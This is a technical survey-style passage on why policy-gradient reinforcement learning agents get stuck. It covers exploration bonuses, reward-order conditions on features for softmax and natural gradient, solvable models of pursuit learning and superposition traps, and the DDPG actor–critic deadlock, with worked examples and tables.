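Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst analyse exploration bonuses in their 2024 paper *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*. A suitable bonus smooths the objective, removing local maxima that are not global while keeping the global maximum. It also changes the sampled gradients and can make training more likely to end at an optimal policy.

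An entropy bonus only pulls the policy towards choosing evenly, so it does not always keep the agent from moving towards a decoy. In the corridor without state features, the agent starts at p = 1/2, where entropy is already at its maximum. The slope there is therefore −0.80 for every value of τ, and the agent still moves towards the decoy.

The bonus also has little effect on a softmax score once an action has become rare. Its push on the score is τp(1 − p) ln((1 − p)/p), or about 0.007τ at p = 0.001. Agarwal and colleagues use a stronger term, the log barrier, which is τ times the average logarithm of the action probabilities. At p = 0.001 its push is about 0.5τ, roughly 70 times as strong. With this term, they prove that the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, 1/(1 − γ), 1/ε and D. Their proof does not cover the usual entropy bonus, and because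 the bound still contains D, it gives no useful guarantee when episodes never start near the reward.

### Equally poor fits with different outcomes

Features can create false peaks even when there is only one state and the agent can represent the best choice. For years, theorists judged features mainly by approximation error, which is how far the best weighted sum of the features is from the true values. They proved that the final policy falls short of the best one by at most an optimization error, which shrinks with training, plus a multiple of the approximation error.

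*Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2023) shows that approximation error can be a poor guide to whether policy gradient methods converge globally. In its three main examples, the agent chooses once among four actions with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6. Each action has two feature values, and the examples differ only in which pair of values belongs to which action.

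| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the action that pays 9 | (0, −2) | (0, −2) | (−1, 0) |
| Features of the action that pays 8 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −2) |
| Features of the action that pays 7 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Features of the action that pays 6 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Approximation error | 14.23 | 14.32 | 14.56 |
| Softmax policy gradient reaches | 9 | 8 | 9 |
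| Natural policy gradient reaches | 9 | 9 | 8 |

An error of about 14 makes the usual guarantee uninformative in all three cases, because no policy can fall more than 3 short of the best reward. The errors are nearly equal, but each algorithm fails on a different example.

All runs began with weights of 6 and 8, which give the action with reward 6 a probability of about 98%. On Example 1, Mei and colleagues ran natural gradient for 85 steps and ordinary softmax gradient for 8.5 million.

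Call the two weights a and b. In Example 2 the scores of the four actions, from the best to the worst, are −2b, b, −a and 2a. For the scores to follow the order of the rewards, three things must hold:

- −2b > b, so b is negative
- b > −a, so a is greater than −b and therefore positive
- −a > 2a, so a is negative

The last two contradict each other, so no weights work. In Example 1 the scores are −2b, −a, b and 2a, and a = b = −1 gives 2, 1, −1 and −2, which is the right order. In Example 3, a = −3 and b = −1 give 3, 2, −1 and −6, which is also the right order. Mei and colleagues say that features have reward order preservation when some weights rank the actions in the same order as their rewards, even if the scores are very far from the rewards.

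The scores also show why softmax gradient stops at 8 in Example 2. When b is large, the agent nearly always takes the action with reward 8. The best action's score is −2b, which is very low, while at least one of the other two scores, −a and 2a, is always zero or higher. So when the agent takes a different action, its reward is almost always 7 or 6. Increasing b raises the return by making those actions rarer, but it also lowers the best action's score even further.

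The exact slope makes the same point. Writing π₉ for the probability of the action that pays 9, and so on, the slope of the return with respect to b is

π₈π₇ + 2π₈π₆ − π₉(3π₈ + 4π₇ + 6π₆)

Every negative term contains π₉, which is tiny when b is large. In *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025) prove that if b starts above 1, it rises at every step and the agent never converges to the best action. Neither more training nor a more accurate gradient can help.

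In Example 1, the agent can still improve from every such point. When it nearly always earns 8, a is very negative and b determines how the remaining probability is split. If b is positive, the agent usually earns 7 when it doesn't earn 8, so the gradient lowers b. Once b is negative, it usually earns 9 in those cases and begins to prefer them.

Natural gradient follows a different calculation. At each step, the version that Mei and colleagues study fits the rewards with a weighted sum of the features, by least squares, and adds a multiple of the fitted values to the scores. In all three examples the feature columns are perpendicular and each has a squared length of 5. For Example 2 the fitted weights are therefore

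(−1 × 7 + 2 × 6)/5 = 1 and (−2 × 9 + 1 × 8)/5 = −2

The fitted rewards are as follows, in order from the action that pays 9 to the action that pays 6.

| | Fitted rewards | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 4.4, −0.8, −2.2, 1.6 | action that pays 9 |
| Example 2 | 4, −2, −1, 2 | action that pays 9 |
| Example 3 | −0.6, 3.6, −1.8, 1.2 | action that pays 8 |

The equation Mei and colleagues print for Example 2 belongs to Example 3, and its last entry has the wrong sign. The corrected values match the outcomes of their simulations.

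### The theorem for natural gradient

Natural gradient adds the same fitted values at every step, so its final choice is easy to predict. Mei and colleagues prove that it converges to the best action from every start if and only if that action has the strictly highest fitted reward, regardless of how the other actions are ordered. When this condition holds, the shortfall shrinks exponentially. In Example 1, ordinary softmax gradient also succeeds, but its shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/t.

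A promising training curve does not show that the condition holds. In another of their examples, six actions have rewards of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, and natural gradient reaches the best action but then leaves it. The fitted rewards are 1, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −1. The second is the highest, so natural gradient must eventually make the action with reward 8 the most likely. With their starting weights and step size, the agent's most likely action changes from the one with reward 4 to the one with reward 9 after about 25 steps, and to the one with reward 8 after about 60. Training stopped at step 50 would therefore appear to have succeeded.

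### Order preservation and its repair

Ordinary softmax gradient is harder to analyse because its direction depends on the current policy. The update can be written as a sum over pairs of actions i and j:

change in θ = η Σ πᵢπⱼ(rᵢ − rⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)

Each pair of actions contributes a comparison to the policy gradient. If action i yields more reward than action j, the comparison moves the weights in the direction xᵢ − xⱼ, which raises i's score relative to j's. The comparison has a larger effect when the agent takes both actions often.

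Suppose some weights w preserve the order of the rewards. Every comparison then moves θ at least partly in the direction of w, because w·(xᵢ − xⱼ) has the same sign as rᵢ − rⱼ. No finite θ is therefore a stationary point, and with a small enough step size and distinct rewards, the policy's probability of choosing one of the actions approaches 1.

To show that this is the best action, Mei and colleagues added a condition called non-domination, which requires each action's feature vector to have a larger dot product with itself than with any other action's vector (xᵢ·xᵢ > xᵢ·xⱼ). They prove in Theorem 1 that order preservation and non-domination together guarantee convergence to the best action from any starting point.

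They also showed why order preservation alone is not enough. In their Proposition 2, three actions have features (0, −2), (−10, 4) and (0, 1), and rewards 4, 2 and −2. The rewards are an exact weighted sum of the features, with weights −1 and −2, so the approximation error is zero. Softmax policy gradient still fails when the agent starts out almost always taking the middle action and taking the worst action eight times as often as the best. Its updates come mostly from comparing the middle action with the worst one, which raises the second weight and so lowers the best action's score and raises the worst action's.

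A small change to this example shows that Theorem 1 is false as stated. Adding the same number to one feature of every action changes neither the policy nor its gradient, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. Adding 6 to the first feature of each action gives the features (6, −2), (−4, 4) and (6, 1). These satisfy non-domination, and the same weights still preserve the order. Learning follows the same path as before, so it still fails.

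Lin and colleagues, a team that includes several of the original authors, report a counterexample too, and replace non-domination with a condition on differences between features. For three actions, numbered from best to worst, it is

(x₂ − x₃)·(x₁ − x₃) > 0

This condition means that learning to prefer the middle action over the worst must also favor the best action over the worst. In Proposition 2 the product is −9. Lin and colleagues prove that, for three actions with distinct rewards, this condition and order preservation together guarantee convergence. If the order is preserved but the product is negative, they can always construct a starting point from which the algorithm fails.

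With more actions, the condition applies to every comparison between a better action i and a worse action j. No comparison may reduce the best action's lead over any action k that has a lower reward than i, and in certain cases the comparison must increase that lead. Example 1 satisfies this condition, but Example 3 does not, because comparing its two best actions reduces the best action's lead over the third. Softmax gradient still reached 9 on Example 3 in the simulation, so the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary. Order preservation is not necessary either, since softmax gradient reached 9 within two million steps in the six-action example, where no weights preserve the order.

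Lin and colleagues also analyze a version without exact gradients, in which the agent tries one action at a time and sees a noisy reward. Under the same feature conditions, the policy still converges to the best action with probability 1. With a suitably small step size, the expected shortfall after T steps is at most a constant divided by T. That constant can be enormous if the best action becomes very unlikely during training, and they cite the exponential lower bound of Li and colleagues as a warning. They also prove convergence for any constant step size, with an average shortfall that eventually shrinks in proportion to (ln T)/T.

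### From one state to many

All the ordering results are for problems with a single choice that is rewarded immediately. They show how shared features can mislead a policy, but not how an agent finds a reward that depends on many correct choices.

With several states, an action's value depends on what the agent does later, so the order of the action values can change during training. In the corridor, going right at the start is worth less than going left until the agent has learned to cross the cells. Features that preserve the final order would initially help the agent learn to go left. Mei and colleagues suggest that preserving the order of the optimal values might make the best policy attract any policy already close to it. They leave open what happens from an arbitrary start, which is the case that matters when a decoy is nearby.

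For many states with features, the best guarantees among these results are for natural gradient, and they still rely on approximation error. After T steps, Agarwal and colleagues bound the shortfall, leaving out constants, by

√((κ × statistical error + D × approximation error)/(1 − γ)³) + 1/((1 − γ)√T)

The statistical error comes from fitting values to a limited number of samples. κ is large when the states used for fitting rarely show some combination of features that matters to the best policy. If the features can express the action values of every policy exactly, the approximation error is zero and the term with D disappears. The designer can then keep κ small, without knowing the best policy, by choosing starting states that cover the range of the features. This guarantee depends on exploration as well as features, because it assumes that the designer can start episodes in those states,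 which is not possible when the agent always starts at the entrance to the corridor.

The ordering theorems make two further assumptions that differ from usual practice. First, they assume fixed features, whereas a neural network changes its features as it learns. Second, the natural-gradient theorem uses a least-squares fit that weights all actions equally. Kakade's original method weights actions by their current probabilities, so its direction can change during training and the prediction from fitted rewards no longer applies.

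### Choosing features without knowing the best action

Order preservation is easy to check once the order of the rewards is known. Mei and colleagues point out that it is a set of linear inequalities, one for each neighbouring pair in the ranking, which linear programming can solve. But anyone who knows the ranking already knows the best action and doesn't need to train an agent to find it.

Features chosen without knowing the rewards are unlikely to preserve the rewards' order when there are many actions and few features. Suppose there are two features and the weight vector turns through a full circle. The order of two actions changes only when the vector is at right angles to the line between their features, which happens twice per turn. The weights can therefore produce at most n(n − 1) of the n! possible orders of n actions. If every order of the rewards is equally likely, the probability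 that the features preserve it is at most 1/(n − 2)!, which is 1/2 for four actions and 1/40,320 for ten. Softmax policy gradient can succeed without order preservation, so these figures understate its chance of success.

Giving each action its own feature always meets the order-preservation condition, whatever the order of the rewards, and also satisfies the condition of Lin and colleagues. But the agent then learns nothing about one action from another. Partial knowledge of the rewards can sometimes avoid this drawback. Suppose a designer knows that the reward either rises or falls steadily with some quantity, but not which. A single feature equal to that quantity preserves the order in both cases, because its weight can be positive or negative. Lin and colleagues note that with only one feature, order preservation is enough to guarantee convergence.

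Adding a helpful feature to a bad set is less reliable. If Example 2 is given a third feature, equal to 1 for the best action and 0 for the others, there are weights that preserve the order. But when training begins from the original start, with a weight of 0 on the new feature, the agent takes the best action so rarely that the new weight grows by less than a millionth during all of training, even with exact gradients. Updates to the old weights keep making the best action less likely, and the return still approaches 8.

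The conditions are therefore more useful for diagnosis. If the designer can calculate the rewards in a small version of the task, a linear program or a least-squares fit on that version can show whether the features are a likely cause of failure. In Example 2, the designer could then replace the features, switch to natural gradient or start from a negative value of b. In Example 3, however, switching to natural gradient would make a working system fail.

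## Solvable models of how features and policies learn together

Unlike the agents in the ordering theorems, most agents learn how to use their features while they learn what to do, and each process affects the other. Researchers can solve the equations of this joint process for a few simple tasks. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a solvable model for policies that learn from high-dimensional input. Two models from 2026 separate the effects of features more clearly. In one, adding features greatly speeds up learning from a rare reward, but in the other, an agent that represents its features as well as possible settles on the worse of two policies.

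### A small target and no features

In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, an agent tries to finish each episode at a target. It first observes a list of features z, such as the target's velocity, and then makes M moves without looking again. The moves add up to an endpoint x. The target's final position f is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The return is

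G = −(α/2) Σ ‖uₜ‖² Δt + g (κ/2π)^(D/2) exp(−κ‖x − f‖²/2)

Here uₜ is the velocity in step t, Δt is the length of a step, and D is the number of spatial dimensions. The first term penalises effort. The second is a bump of reward centred on the target, and the agent must stop within about 1/√κ of the centre to get much of it. The parameter κ therefore controls how sparse the reward is. Raising κ from 1 to 100 shrinks the rewarded radius from 1 to 0.1.

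The policy chooses each velocity by adding noise of a fixed size to an average. The average is a constant, called the bias, plus a weighted sum of the features. REINFORCE adjusts the bias and the weights in steps so small that the randomness of individual episodes averages out.

Suppose there are no features, only one spatial dimension and a negligible cost of effort. Let d be the distance from the agent's average endpoint to the target. The noise scatters the actual endpoints around that average, which has the same effect on the average reward as widening the target. The average reward is g × p_hit, where

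p_hit = exp(−d²/2v) / √(2πv)

and v is 1/κ plus the variance that the noise gives the endpoint. The paper calls p_hit the hitting probability, although it is strictly a probability density. The effective width of the target is √v.

Differentiating the average reward shows that d shrinks at the rate ηg(d/v)p_hit, where η is the learning rate. With the squared distance measured in effective widths, E = d²/v, this becomes

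dE/dt = −cE exp(−E/2)

where c collects the constants. The time needed to reduce the error from E₀ to E₁ is therefore

(1/c) ∫ exp(E/2)/E dE, from E₁ to E₀

For a distant target, this time is roughly 2exp(E₀/2)/(cE₀), which grows exponentially with the initial error. In units of 1/c, the agent takes about 10 to get within a tenth of a width of the target when it starts two widths away, 445 when it starts four away, and 3.9 million when it starts six away. Starting from six widths, it spends more than 99% of the time getting to five. After that, it hits the target often enough to learn quickly.

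The gradient always points towards the target, so this is a plateau. The learning time grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, because each one typically adds to the initial distance.

### How variable features widen the target

Now suppose the target's position also depends on one feature, its velocity z, which varies between episodes with mean 0 and variance s. Let w be the error in the weight the agent gives this feature. If the agent's average endpoint is six widths to the left of the target's average position, the agent misses by −6 + wz. When w = 0, it lands six widths to the left every time, but when w is large and positive, it overreacts to the velocity and in some episodes hits the target as a result.

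Averaged over all velocities, the reward has the same form as before, but the variance v is replaced by

V = v + sw²

The average reward rises with V while V is below d² and falls once V exceeds d². When the agent is more than one effective width from the target, gradient ascent therefore increases a small weight error until V = d². The agent's response to the feature becomes less accurate because the larger error makes the agent hit the target more often.

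At V = d² the hitting probability is proportional to 1/d, so it no longer falls exponentially with distance. Six widths away, it rises from about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to about 0.10 of its value at the centre of an unwidened target, which gives the agent enough reward to correct its bias. As d shrinks, so does the best V, and once the agent is within one effective width, the weight moves to its correct value.

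In several dimensions, the weight errors grow along the line from the agent's average endpoint to the target and shrink in all other directions. The paper calls this an implicit curriculum because the task gets harder as the agent improves.

A designer can produce the same effect with noise. The paper calculates how much exploration maximises the average reward at each moment and finds the same condition, that the variance of the misses should equal the squared distance. The learning time then grows only with the cube of the initial distance. The table gives the time to get within a tenth of a width, in the same units as before. A width is 1/√κ, and the baseline noise is assumed to be negligible.

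| Initial distance | Fixed, negligible noise | Noise matched to the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 widths | 10 | 13 |
| 4 widths | 445 | 74 |
| 6 widths | 3.9 million | 241 |

Matched noise is slightly slower when the agent starts two widths away because it maximises the reward rather than the speed of improvement. A distant agent would move about 1.9 times as fast with a third of that variance.

Matching the noise requires knowing the target's distance and direction, which is what the agent is trying to learn. Variable features help without that knowledge. But the weights also change only in response to hits, so their rate of change contains the same factor p_hit. If the target is far away and the weight errors start small, the weights also grow slowly, and a weight that starts exactly right never moves. The cubic law applies to features only in the limit of very large s, where the weights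 adjust almost instantly compared with the bias. Features that barely vary between episodes would help little.

### Why the number of moves matters little

Almost all the reward in this task comes at the end, yet the number of moves M had no noticeable effect on learning time in simulations with 500 random starts. This seems to conflict with the corridor, where each additional cell doubles the wait for the first large reward.

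The tasks differ in how their actions combine. A single mistake in the corridor ends the episode, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of getting each step right. In the pursuit task, the moves add up and only their sum has to be correct, so a later step to the right can make up for an earlier step too far to the left. The model also starts the agent with the same spread of endpoints whatever M is, and raises the learning rate in proportion to M. The claim in the paper's title therefore applies to tasks in which errors can cancel, but not to combination locks.

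Allowing more moves adds a second phase of learning. The agent first reaches the target by an uneven route, because the reward at the target depends only on the endpoint. The effort cost then gradually evens out the moves. Once the agent is close to the target, the unevenness shrinks at a rate proportional to α/T, where T is the length of the episode. The endpoint error shrinks faster because the target reward adds a term to its rate. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) reports that agents in a related model also tend to learn to reach the target before they learn to move efficiently.

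The solution depends on strong simplifications. The policy is linear, the agent cannot react to what it observes during an episode, and each step has its own parameters. Most real policies share parameters between steps, which would change the equations. The model also cannot show data starvation, because the randomness of individual episodes averages out.

The assumption that effort is only lightly penalized matters most for shortcut policies, because standing still saves effort and can trap the agent. In the one-dimensional case without features, suppose g and the effective width are both 1 and the target is six widths from where a motionless agent stays. An effort coefficient α/T of one in a million is then enough to create a local optimum near standing still, because the reward gradient toward the target is even smaller there. Reaching the target remains the better policy until the coefficient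 is about 0.02. Between these two values, an agent that starts near zero effort stays there however long it trains.

### Three features in two dimensions

In the pursuit model, every feature has its own weights, so representing one feature does not leave less room for the others. A neural network often has to fit many features into a smaller number of dimensions, which it can do by superposition, giving features overlapping directions. When two overlapping features occur together, each disturbs the agent's reading of the other, so superposition does little harm if they rarely occur together.

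Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can keep an agent on a worse policy. In their simplest task, the agent chooses between two branches, S and E, and then sees two of three random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. On S it sees numbers 1 and 3 or numbers 2 and 3, with equal probability. On E it sees 1 and 3 or 1 and 2. The agent stores what it sees in a two-dimensional code and has to reproduce both numbers from that code. Its reward is a base amount, 0 on S and 0.5 on E, minus the squared errors.

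The code gives each number a direction in the plane. The agent adds up the numbers along their directions and reads each one back by projecting the result onto that number's direction. It recovers two numbers exactly if their directions are perpendicular. If numbers 1 and 2 share a direction, the code contains only their sum, and the agent reports the sum for both. Each answer is then off by the other number, so the squared errors add up to 2 on average.

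Three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular. An agent that always chooses S never sees numbers 1 and 2 together, so its best code gives them the same direction and gives 3 a perpendicular one, with no error on S. On E, 1 and 2 appear together half the time, so the average loss is 1 and the return is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. An agent that always chooses E would let 2 and 3 share a direction.

| Code fitted to | Return on S | Return on E |
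|---|---|---|
| S only | 0 | −0.5 |
| E only | −1 | 0.5 |

While the code is fitted to S, the agent correctly estimates that E yields less reward. If it switched to E and refitted the code, it would earn 0.5 without additional dimensions.

### Two stable policies

Let p be the probability of choosing E, and let g₁₂ be the squared cosine of the angle between the directions of numbers 1 and 2, with g₁₃ and g₂₃ defined in the same way. Apart from a constant for noise, the best code for the agent's own data minimises

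p g₁₂ + g₁₃ + (1 − p) g₂₃

Overlap between 1 and 2 does little harm when p is small, because the agent rarely sees the two together. Shi and colleagues solve this problem exactly. For every p up to (3 − √5)/2, about 0.38, the best code gives 1 and 2 exactly the same direction. Above about 0.62, it gives 2 and 3 the same direction. Between these two values of p, the directions change continuously.

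Now suppose the agent always has the best code for its current p, knows the return of each branch exactly and follows the natural policy gradient. If δ is the advantage of E in base reward, then

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(δ − g₁₂ + g₂₃)

By their Theorem 1, both pure policies are stable for any δ between 0 and 1, with a single unstable threshold between them in the probability of choosing E. An agent that starts below the threshold ends up always choosing S, and one that starts above it ends up always choosing E. In the worked example, δ = 0.5 and the threshold is about 0.436, so an agent that starts by choosing E 43% of the time learns to avoid it, while one that starts at 44% learns to choose it always.

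The policy p = 0 is a true local optimum, even when the code is refitted perfectly at each p. The return is 0 at p = 0, falls to about −0.20 at the threshold and rises to 0.5 at p = 1. If an agent starts at p = 0.3, its return climbs steadily from −0.15 to 0 as it abandons the better branch. Neither the training curve nor the quality of the fit would reveal a problem.

More exploration is also a weak remedy. In the corridor, the agent learned the cells when it was made to go right in one episode out of 20. Here the trap remains under any rule that forces the agent to choose E with a fixed minimum probability below 0.38. It remains even though the agent has enough experience with E, because the fitting procedure minimizes average loss, and errors on E affect that average less than errors on S.

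Several variations leave the trap in place:

- Every number can appear equally often on both branches, so that only the pairings differ. With 2d numbers in d dimensions, the trap then exists when δ is below 1/(d − 1).
- The agent can learn its reading rule separately from the code. If the code also contains noise of variance σ², the trap exists for δ below 1/(1 + σ²)². An advantage of 0.5 still leads to a trap if the noise variance is positive but less than about 0.41.
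- The code can learn gradually alongside the policy. The worse policy still attracts nearby agents, however fast or slow the code adapts.

Shi and colleagues also show that a trap can arise whenever there are at least two dimensions and more features than dimensions, for some choice of pairings and rewards, and only then. If there are enough dimensions for every feature, the code has no interference to cause a trap. With a single dimension, all codes are equally bad, so refitting cannot help.

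### How much replay is enough

Replay, which trains on stored experience as well as new data, can keep the neglected branch important to the code. If a fraction α of the fitting data comes from storage, and the best action makes up a share ν of that stored data, the action has a weight of at least αν even if the agent has stopped choosing it.

Let Δ be the best action's lead over the next best when each has a code of its own. Let ε be the unavoidable cost of sharing one code: for each code, take its largest excess loss on any action, and choose the code that makes this as small as possible. With exact fitting and exact returns, Shi and colleagues prove that the agent converges to the best action, from any start that gives it some probability, if

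αν > ε/Δ

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can be very strict. In the three-number task, ε is 7/16, and dividing storage equally between the branches gives ν = 1/2. The condition then becomes α > 7/(8δ), which no α can satisfy when δ = 0.5. Under the exact equations, however, the agent escapes from every start if the weight of E in the fitting data stays above 0.436, which happens once replay makes up more than about 87% of the data.

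Even then, the replay keeps the code from adapting fully to E. With 90% replay, the agent learns to choose E but earns only about 0.24. It can reach 0.5 only after the replay stops and the code adjusts to the new policy.

Other remedies act on different parts of the loop. A penalty on overlapping directions can separate numbers 1 and 2 slightly but still leave enough interference to make E unattractive. A weak entropy bonus makes the agent visit E more often without changing the code. A strong bonus leaves only one stable policy, but that policy mixes the branches and may not maximise the return.

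### Neural networks in the same task

The first experiment by Shi and colleagues tests whether the pairings alone can reverse the ranking of the branches. They fitted two-dimensional codes for four numbers to two datasets, one with 40% of its observations from E and the other with 60%. Each number appeared equally often and with the same values in both datasets. Both codes reached a loss of about 0.5802, where the minimum possible was 0.58, but E earned 0.496 less than S with one code and 1.496 more with the other. In larger versions, with 16 or 32 numbers in two or four dimensions, they started the policy evenly between the branches and let it keep learning. In all 40 runs of each condition, the policy moved towards the branch on which the code had first been fitted.

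They then trained neural networks on the three-number task with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The networks had nonlinear encoders and learned their reading rules separately. A fixed bottleneck restricted the representation to 2 or 64 dimensions without changing the number of parameters. Each condition had 100 runs.

| Dimensions | Initial probability of E | Runs that ended preferring S | E's return minus S's | Average return |
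|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.095 | 96 | −0.313 | −0.251 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.651 | −0.121 |
| 64 | 0.095 | 0 | 0.153 | −0.026 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.154 | −0.028 |

The most informative comparison is between the two groups that began by choosing E less than 10% of the time. All 100 networks with 64 dimensions recovered, but only four with two dimensions did, so too little experience with E cannot by itself explain the difference. The two-dimensional networks also showed the expected interference, with stronger disturbance between the two numbers that appear together only on E.

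A four-stage version of the task has a more familiar shortcut. At each stage, the agent can try to leave with an immediate reward or advance towards a larger one at the end. If it fails to reproduce the numbers, it must repeat the stage, which uses up its limited time. Networks with two dimensions earned an average reward of 0.61, and those with 64 earned 1.67. Advancing yielded less reward than leaving in all 60 runs with two dimensions and more in all 60 runs with 64.

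Shi and colleagues next tested whether practice in the later stages could make up for a lack of space. They made two copies of each partly trained network and continued training both. One copy always started at the first stage, while the other started at all four stages equally often for a while before returning to normal starts. The figures are average final returns over 20 pairs.

| Network | First-stage starts only | All stages, then first-stage starts |
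|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 0.468 | 1.234 |
| 2 dimensions, encoder frozen | −0.326 | 1.066 |
| 64 dimensions | 1.673 | 1.676 |

The gains in narrow networks are large, but the frozen encoders complicate the explanation. Their codes could not change, so the improvement must have come from the reading rule, the policy or the value estimates. Access to the later stages evidently helps by giving the agent practice there, as the theorems on starting states suggest. Better sharing of directions may also help, and measured interference did fall from 0.259 to 0.039 when the encoder could learn.

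### Tests on public benchmarks

In DoorKey, a small grid world from the MiniGrid collection, the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Shi and colleagues let PPO agents start some episodes after these intermediate steps. Success from the normal start improved in 11 of 12 paired comparisons, including five of six with frozen encoders. Varying only the state of the door and the position of the key at the moment of decision improved the agents' choices at the door in all 12 comparisons. It improved success from the normal start, where the agent must first reach the door, in only seven.

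They continued training two kinds of agent, TD-MPC2 and SAC, on two simulated-robot tasks from DMControl. TD-MPC2 learns a model of its environment and plans with it, while SAC is an actor–critic method with a built-in entropy bonus. The table shows average returns after equal amounts of additional training.

| Change in training | TD-MPC2, turning a finger | TD-MPC2, hopping | SAC, turning a finger | SAC, hopping |
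|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 749.3 | 177.1 | 257.7 | 39.9 |
| Replay balanced across phases of the task | 863.3 | 206.0 | 269.2 | 28.8 |
| Weak overlap penalty | 825.6 | 184.3 | 247.6 | 51.4 |
| Strong overlap penalty | 782.6 | 103.0 | 265.5 | 32.6 |
| Strongest entropy setting | 797.8 | 217.2 | 227.5 | 19.4 |

Balanced replay helped TD-MPC2 on both tasks in all three of its original training runs. For SAC, it made little difference on one task and lowered the return on the other. More entropy gave the best hopping result, which the theory gives no particular reason to expect. The overlap penalty helped at some strengths and harmed at others. The reported spreads come from repeated evaluations of selected networks, so they do not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

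The last test ran DreamerV3 on the survival game Crafter, where experience with advanced tools is rare. DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its world and practises inside that model. Shi and colleagues grouped stored experience by the best tool the agent held and divided a quarter of the model's training weight equally among the groups. The agent never received the groupings as input. With this weighting, the average cumulative score over one million steps was 8.43, up from 7.83 without it, and the score improved in all three pairs of runs.

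These results support giving rare but important situations more weight in training. They are weak evidence that the superposition trap occurs outside the constructed tasks. The paper acknowledges that the gains on public benchmarks do not isolate superposition as their cause, and balanced replay and varied starting points would also help an agent whose only problem was too little practice.

### Extra features with and without extra room

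Adding features has different effects in the two models because the models rest on different assumptions about space. In the pursuit model, each new feature comes with its own weights, one for every spatial dimension and time step, so an error in one weight can grow and spread the agent's endpoints without damaging its response to any other feature. In the superposition model, the number of dimensions is fixed. Two numbers fit perfectly in two dimensions and leave no trap, but adding a third creates a trap even though the agent needs the information it carries.

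The remedies also differ. Exploration noise can substitute for variable features in the pursuit model, while a wider representation is the more direct remedy in the superposition model.

This suggests testing an agent that settles on a shortcut by widening its representation while keeping the inputs, initial policy and number of parameters the same, as in the comparison between 2 and 64 dimensions. If the agent then learns the better policy, its features were competing for space in the narrower representation. If widening doesn't help but more varied behaviour does, the agent was probably on a plateau or short of useful experience.

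Neither model covers a narrow network with highly variable features. In such a network, features would share directions, so the larger weights that help the agent find a distant target could also disturb its response to other features. The models don't determine whether the gain in hits would outweigh that interference.

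## Experiments that place an easy reward in the agent's way

When an agent settles on a poor policy in a large game, the cause could be its features, exploration, reward or algorithm. Researchers can separate these causes by building small tasks, placing every reward themselves, and changing one thing at a time. Several of the tests below date from 2019 to 2021 and use the standard algorithms of those years. Those from 2025 and 2026 tend to vary the reward within a single task, which makes the cause easier to identify.

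### An actor and a critic that hold each other in place

The smallest of these tasks traps an agent without any decoy. *The Problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) starts the agent at position 0 on a line and lets it move up to 0.1 to the left or right at each step. Any move that takes it below 0 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so any first step to the left succeeds.

The algorithm, DDPG, is an actor–critic method for continuous actions. Its actor outputs one action π(s) for each state instead of a set of probabilities, and the program adds noise to that action for exploration. The critic estimates Q(s, a) from stored experience, using the target

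r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

without the second term if the episode has ended. The actor then shifts its action in whichever direction the critic's estimate rises, which depends only on the slope of Q(s, a) at a = π(s).

With DDPG's usual noise, 6% of runs failed. That noise is weak at the start of an episode, so Matheron and colleagues replaced it with a uniformly random action on 10% of steps. This gives the agent at least a 5% chance of succeeding on its first step, whatever the actor does. About 1% of runs still failed after 100,000 steps, and all of them ended with an actor that always moved right by 0.1. Both rates come from 10,000 runs.

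In the failed runs, the agent kept finding the reward but learned nothing from it. After each unsuccessful 50-step episode, the program trained on 5,000 stored samples, of which about six on average were rewarded moves.

Before the agent has received any reward, the actor follows accidental slopes in the untrained critic to one extreme, always left or always right. If it ends up going right, the critic learns the values of a policy that always goes right. A move that crosses 0 is worth 1, and every other move is worth 0, because the actor would go right forever afterwards. For example, after a move from 0.15 to 0.05, one more step to the left would earn the reward. But the critic's target uses the actor's own action at 0.05, which is to go right, so the target is γQ(0.05, 0.1) = 0. Q-learning would use the best action there and get γ.

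At this point neither the actor nor the critic can change. The critic's estimate is 0 at the actor's chosen action and at all nearby actions, so the slope is zero and the actor does not move. While the actor is fixed, the critic's estimates already match their targets on every possible sample. Matheron and colleagues prove that this pair is a fixed point regardless of the training data. They also tested this by letting the optimal policy choose all actions after 20,000 steps, and the runs that were already stuck did not recover.

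An early reward prevents the deadlock because the actor has not yet drifted far. The 63% of runs that found the reward within 50 steps all succeeded, compared with 87% of the runs that found no reward in the first 1,600 steps.

The argument extends to any deterministic task with rewards only at the end. In such a task, an action's value under a fixed policy depends on the size of the final reward and on a whole number of steps, so the value changes in jumps and is flat between them. But the critic is a neural network, which cannot represent a sharp jump and usually smooths it into a slope that leads the actor towards the reward. This is why only 1% of runs fail although about half of the actors drift to the right. In one failed run, the network instead formed a dip between the actor's action and the rewarded ones.

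In its ideal form, the deadlock is a plateau with a slope of exactly zero. Neither more data nor an exact gradient would move the actor, so a lack of data is not the cause. Matheron and colleagues resolved the deadlock with a different actor update, which sampled 100 actions and trained the actor to imitate the one with the highest estimated value. Success quickly reached 100%, as it did with SAC, which uses a stochastic actor.

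In a harder task, a simulated running robot earned reward only above a certain speed. The new update also beat ordinary DDPG on this task, over six runs. Matheron and colleagues then let a well-trained policy control one episode in every 20, so the stored experience always included good running. DDPG improved greatly but still did not solve the task, so a lack of good experience explained only part of the failure.

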